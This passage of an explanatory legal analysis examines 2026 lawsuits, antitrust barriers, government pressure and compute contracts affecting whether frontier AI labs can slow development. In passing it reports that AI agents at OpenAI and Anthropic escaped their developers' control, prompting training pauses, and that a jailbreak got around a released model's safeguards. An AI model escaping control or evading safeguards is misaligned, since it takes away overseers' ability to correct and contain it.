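The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 12 goes furthest, seeking to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing advanced systems that the plaintiffs say spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Claims Journal reported in November that the plaintiffs cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

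They chose California's Unfair Competition Law, which suits them better than negligence would. It does not require them to prove that a particular model injured a particular person, and its main remedy for private plaintiffs is an injunction, which is what they want.

The nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, and *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) can support their case. The California Supreme Court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because the group had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. Staff time can count as a loss if the work served the organization's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits' claim that they had to divert resources closely follows the doctors' argument.

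People who sued to stop a feared catastrophe without such a loss have done badly in court. In 2008, two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. Defense lawyers will surely cite the case, although the danger from AI is much better supported, since the companies themselves describe it and their agents have already escaped.

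The nonprofits will find it harder to prove that building advanced AI is "unfair". California courts have not settled on one test. Some judges weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, while others require a violation of a public policy expressed in a statute or regulation. The developers would probably do well under either test. They can point to many benefits, and to SB 53, which the legislature passed in response to the danger and which regulates frontier models without prohibiting them. Judges can also decline to apply the unfair competition law when a case would require them to make complicated economic policy.

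Courts have been more willing to halt a risky technology when someone skipped a step that a statute required. In 1984, a federal judge blocked scientists from spraying genetically engineered bacteria on a California potato field because the government had approved the test without a proper environmental review. An appeals court largely agreed, and the test went ahead in 1987 after further reviews. No American statute requires a comparable review before a company trains or releases an AI model, so the nonprofits cannot ask a court to stop a company for skipping one.

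The bond requirement is another obstacle. A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses in case the court later decides the order was wrong. If three months of delay cost each of the five companies $5 billion, the losses would total $25 billion, far more than any advocacy group could guarantee. The nonprofits could wait for a final judgment instead, but that might take years, and the models they fear would be on sale by then.

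Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed four days later, also relies on the Unfair Competition Law but avoids several of these problems. As a public official, he does not have to post a bond or show that he lost money. His case also concerns only one company and an attack that has already happened.

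## Laws and contracts that discourage slowing down

A board that delays a model on its own can expect courts to defer to its decision. Rival developers that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, although several of their leaders say a joint slowdown is the kind they want. A company that slows down alone avoids that risk but must still pay for the computing power it has ordered. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of such payments, which put more pressure on its release decisions than any fiduciary duty does.

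### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains someone's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Prosecutors can seek fines of up to $100 million for companies and prison terms of up to ten years for individuals. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

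A plaintiff has to prove that the rivals agreed, but doesn't need a signed document. In a 1939 case, a theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter proposing restrictions on cheap cinemas. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from the way they complied. But acting alike is not enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each had its own good reasons to.

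Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which works in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by improving the product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

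Competition authorities have treated agreements to slow down a technology as violations. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would say that they, unlike the carmakers, were holding back something dangerous rather than equipment that protected the public, but American courts have left little room for that distinction.

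### Why safety is a weak defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price. It argued that an engineer who won a job with the lowest bid might cut corners, and that buildings and bridges could fail as a result. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 without deciding whether the danger was real. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that exceptions to the Sherman Act for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Under the ruling, competitors who think safety requires an exception must get it from Congress.

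AI developers who defended a joint slowdown would be making nearly the same argument, but about early releases instead of low bids. They might do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. In 1984, the Court accepted that college sports teams need some common rules to have a product to sell, although it struck down the television restrictions at issue. Developers could argue that a shared safety test makes the market larger because businesses will not buy AI they cannot trust. That argument is plausible for a test, but much harder to make for an agreement to improve all models more slowly.

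The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies agree to do.

| What rival developers do | Likely position under section 1 |
| --- | --- |
| One delays a model without consulting the others | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask the government to slow everyone down | Lawful; the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961 |
| They warn one another about security flaws and dangerous behavior | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and launch dates |
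| They adopt a common safety test, and each decides what to do about the results | Probably lawful if they don't use it to shut out competitors |
| They agree that nobody will release a model that fails the test | Uncertain |
| They agree to slow all progress until safety research catches up | Probably unlawful without some form of legal clearance |

### The statements behind the subscribers' lawsuit

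In an essay from the spring or early summer of 2026, Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. On June 29, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

A month later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

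On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

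Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. The plaintiffs say the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint", according to Huamani. The companies did not immediately comment, and no detailed response was publicly known by early December.

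### Testing the subscribers' argument

The plaintiffs have to establish four things:

1. The companies agreed to slow down.
2. Slower progress restrains competition.
3. Safety does not excuse the restraint.
4. Subscribers lost money because of it.

The evidence of an agreement is weak. Public statements can count as evidence, and in 1990 the federal appeals court that covers California let a case against oil companies continue partly because they had publicly announced their prices. But those announcements gave actual prices, while Amodei and his rivals are not known to have agreed on a speed, a start date or a way to catch cheats.

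The companies can also point to independent reasons for wanting a slowdown. A few days before Amodei's essay, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had shared safety standards. His reason was that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training in 2026 just after losing control of its own agents.

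The July statement adds little to the plaintiffs' case because its signers were asking the government to act, which the plaintiffs say they don't object to. Private conversations would matter more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said in late July he had discussed the need to slow AI development. If a judge let the case continue, the plaintiffs could find out whether rivals took part in any such talks.

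The claim that slower progress restrains competition is much stronger. AI companies compete mainly on how capable their models are, so agreeing to improve them more slowly resembles agreeing to make a worse product. The engineers' case favors the plaintiffs on safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even argues that private agreements among these companies would make AI more dangerous by leaving safety to self-interested firms. His argument is somewhat persuasive, since an agreement written by the four companies could also protect them from new rivals.

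Proving a loss would be difficult. Subscribers still get the models they pay for, and Amodei wrote that even after a slowdown, "progress will still seem fast". The plaintiffs would have to show how much better ChatGPT or Claude would have been without the September statements. Even if they did, the damages might be bearable. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a joint slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them:

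- **Loss in a year:** 20 million × $20 × 5% × 12 = $240 million.
- **Tripled damages:** $720 million, or about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Business customers, which account for most of Anthropic's revenue, could also sue. Each defendant in an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all of the damages.

The subscribers' lawsuit will probably fail unless private messages reveal a real agreement between the companies. But if the companies signed a contract to slow down until safety research caught up, they would give the subscribers the agreement they now lack. The case may discourage a joint slowdown even if the subscribers lose, because any competent lawyer would now tell executives to stop discussing one with their rivals.

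### How the companies could get permission

Huamani reports that Amodei, in his essay, asked the government to address this problem by mediating the companies' discussions or at least issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption" to start building confidence in its safety.

Several legal routes exist, with different strengths:

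- **A Justice Department review letter.** The companies describe their plan and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.
- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** Companies that register a joint research venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of triple. The law was written for rivals who want to do research together, so an agreement to do less research fits it badly.
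- **The Defense Production Act.** Federal officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, which gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.
- **An exemption from Congress.** This would be the safest route because Congress could bar private lawsuits too.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to what Amodei wanted without new legislation, but the administration would have to support its use. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, saying that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticized the industry, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. He feared that very powerful companies would use it to collude. That concern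 is reasonable for a broad exemption, but less so for permission to compare safety tests.

American permission would also not bind other governments. European competition law lets companies defend an agreement that promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, but a pact to slow progress would be hard to defend on those grounds.

The companies would not need permission to obey a law that slowed them all down, because each would be following an order, not an agreement. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken toward them on its own. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus commits it to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and treats the rest of the plan as useless unless the whole industry joins.

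### Proposals for shared limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit on capability would be a perplexity that no lab's model could go below without the required safeguards.

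Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

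The exchange helps the defendants in the subscribers' case, because companies that still disagree in December about how to measure progress can hardly have agreed in September to slow it. But adopting the proposal would put them at greater legal risk than before, since a shared ceiling on quality is a clear term of the kind the September statements lacked. The proposal would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, because a lab with good safeguards could pass each limit, but signing it without clearance would still be a large risk.

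### Federal pressure on Anthropic

Antitrust law does not stop a company from restricting its own models, but the federal government can still make that expensive. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems.

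Anthropic sued, with mixed results. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated the First Amendment. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

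The designation penalized caution about how customers use a model rather than about when to release one, but other developers will have noticed the consequences of refusing. Anthropic's directors had no legal duty to accept the government's terms, and the business judgment rule would protect their decision to decline them, though it could not protect the company from losing a very large customer.

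That summer, the government instead ordered an AI company to restrict access to its models. On June 9, Anthropic released two powerful models: Claude Mythos 5, for approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, for wider use with extra safeguards. Three days later, officials ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for everyone, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

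Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The order's effect was temporary, and Anthropic was selling Fable again by the autumn.

Losing a flagship product three days after launch is a far greater penalty than any fine under SB 53, so the suspension order gave developers a strong reason to test their safeguards before release. It may also have made them less willing to tell officials about jailbreaks. A June 2 executive order had invited, but not required, developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. A company that fears a sudden suspension has to judge whether sharing a model early would make one more or less likely.

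The administration's actions have not consistently favored or discouraged caution. Officials punished Anthropic in February for restricting its models, then made it restrict them further in June. By September, Trump was rejecting calls for general limits. A developer that wants to avoid conflict with the government may reasonably conclude that it should follow the administration's current position at least as closely as its own test results.

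### What Anthropic owes for computing power

Developers rent most of their computing power and have to order it years before they know how much they will sell. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. With purchase commitments included, the total had reached $900.9 billion by November 10. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

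Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Contracted future revenue was about $10.8 billion in June, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's warning to investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

The payments are large even compared with Anthropic's sales:

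- **Revenue:** Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month.
- **Commitments due in the first year:** $70.7 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $5.9 billion a month.
- **Average through 2030:** $451.6 billion ÷ 51 months ≈ $8.9 billion a month.

If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level for a year, they would bring in $67.8 billion, about $3 billion less than the payments due, and the company would still have to pay its staff. It had $131 billion on hand before its stock offering, so it could survive a bad year, but not a slowdown that lasted until researchers solved alignment.

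### Why fixed payments make a delay more expensive

The payments affect the company's decision about whether to delay a model because they fall due either way, so the company can't save that money when it sells less.

Suppose a three-month delay costs Anthropic $10 billion in sales. Kahn reports that the company earns a little over two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, so it would have spent nearly $5 billion on computing to make those sales.

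| | Pays only for what it uses | Pays a fixed amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost sales | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Computing costs saved | $5 billion | Nothing |
| Cost of the delay | $5 billion | $10 billion |

The fixed contract doubles the cost of the same delay. The real difference would be smaller if Anthropic could use the idle computers for safety tests or for training the next model. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, so it would have little trouble finding work for spare machines, but that work would not bring in money to pay for the contract.

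A supplier can also enforce its rights much more easily than a stockholder who dislikes a delay. If Anthropic stopped paying for a data center, the supplier could sue in its own name for a sum written in the contract, and the directors' good faith or caution would not be a defense.

A government order to stop might protect a developer from contract claims better than a voluntary delay would. Many contracts excuse a party from performing if a new law prevents it, although courts are reluctant to excuse missed payments because a company can usually still pay. This possible protection gives a cautious developer another reason to prefer regulation to slowing down alone.

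### How firm the commitments are

The contracts bind Anthropic less tightly than their total value implies. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's description of the deal (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could therefore leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. The same clause lets SpaceX, a direct competitor, cut off a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months.

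Suppliers might also agree to a new payment schedule rather than bankrupt a customer. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, a stake worth about $200 billion at the offering price, so it could lose more by ruining the company than by waiting for its money. However, Google also sells a rival model, which makes it harder to predict whether it would wait.

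Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its orders around a low growth forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it can pay for them even if demand is weak. Money set aside for weak demand could also cover a safety delay. The plan offers less protection if the delay comes when demand is already weak, which is also when a board would most want a new model to sell.

When directors approve these contracts, they decide how much room they will have for caution, often years before anyone writes a safety report on the model in question. The business judgment rule protects that decision just as it protects a decision to release a model. A board could keep its options open by asking for more cancellation rights or shorter terms, but it would pay for them. Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than its long-term contracts charge.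 The company named this as one of the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss.
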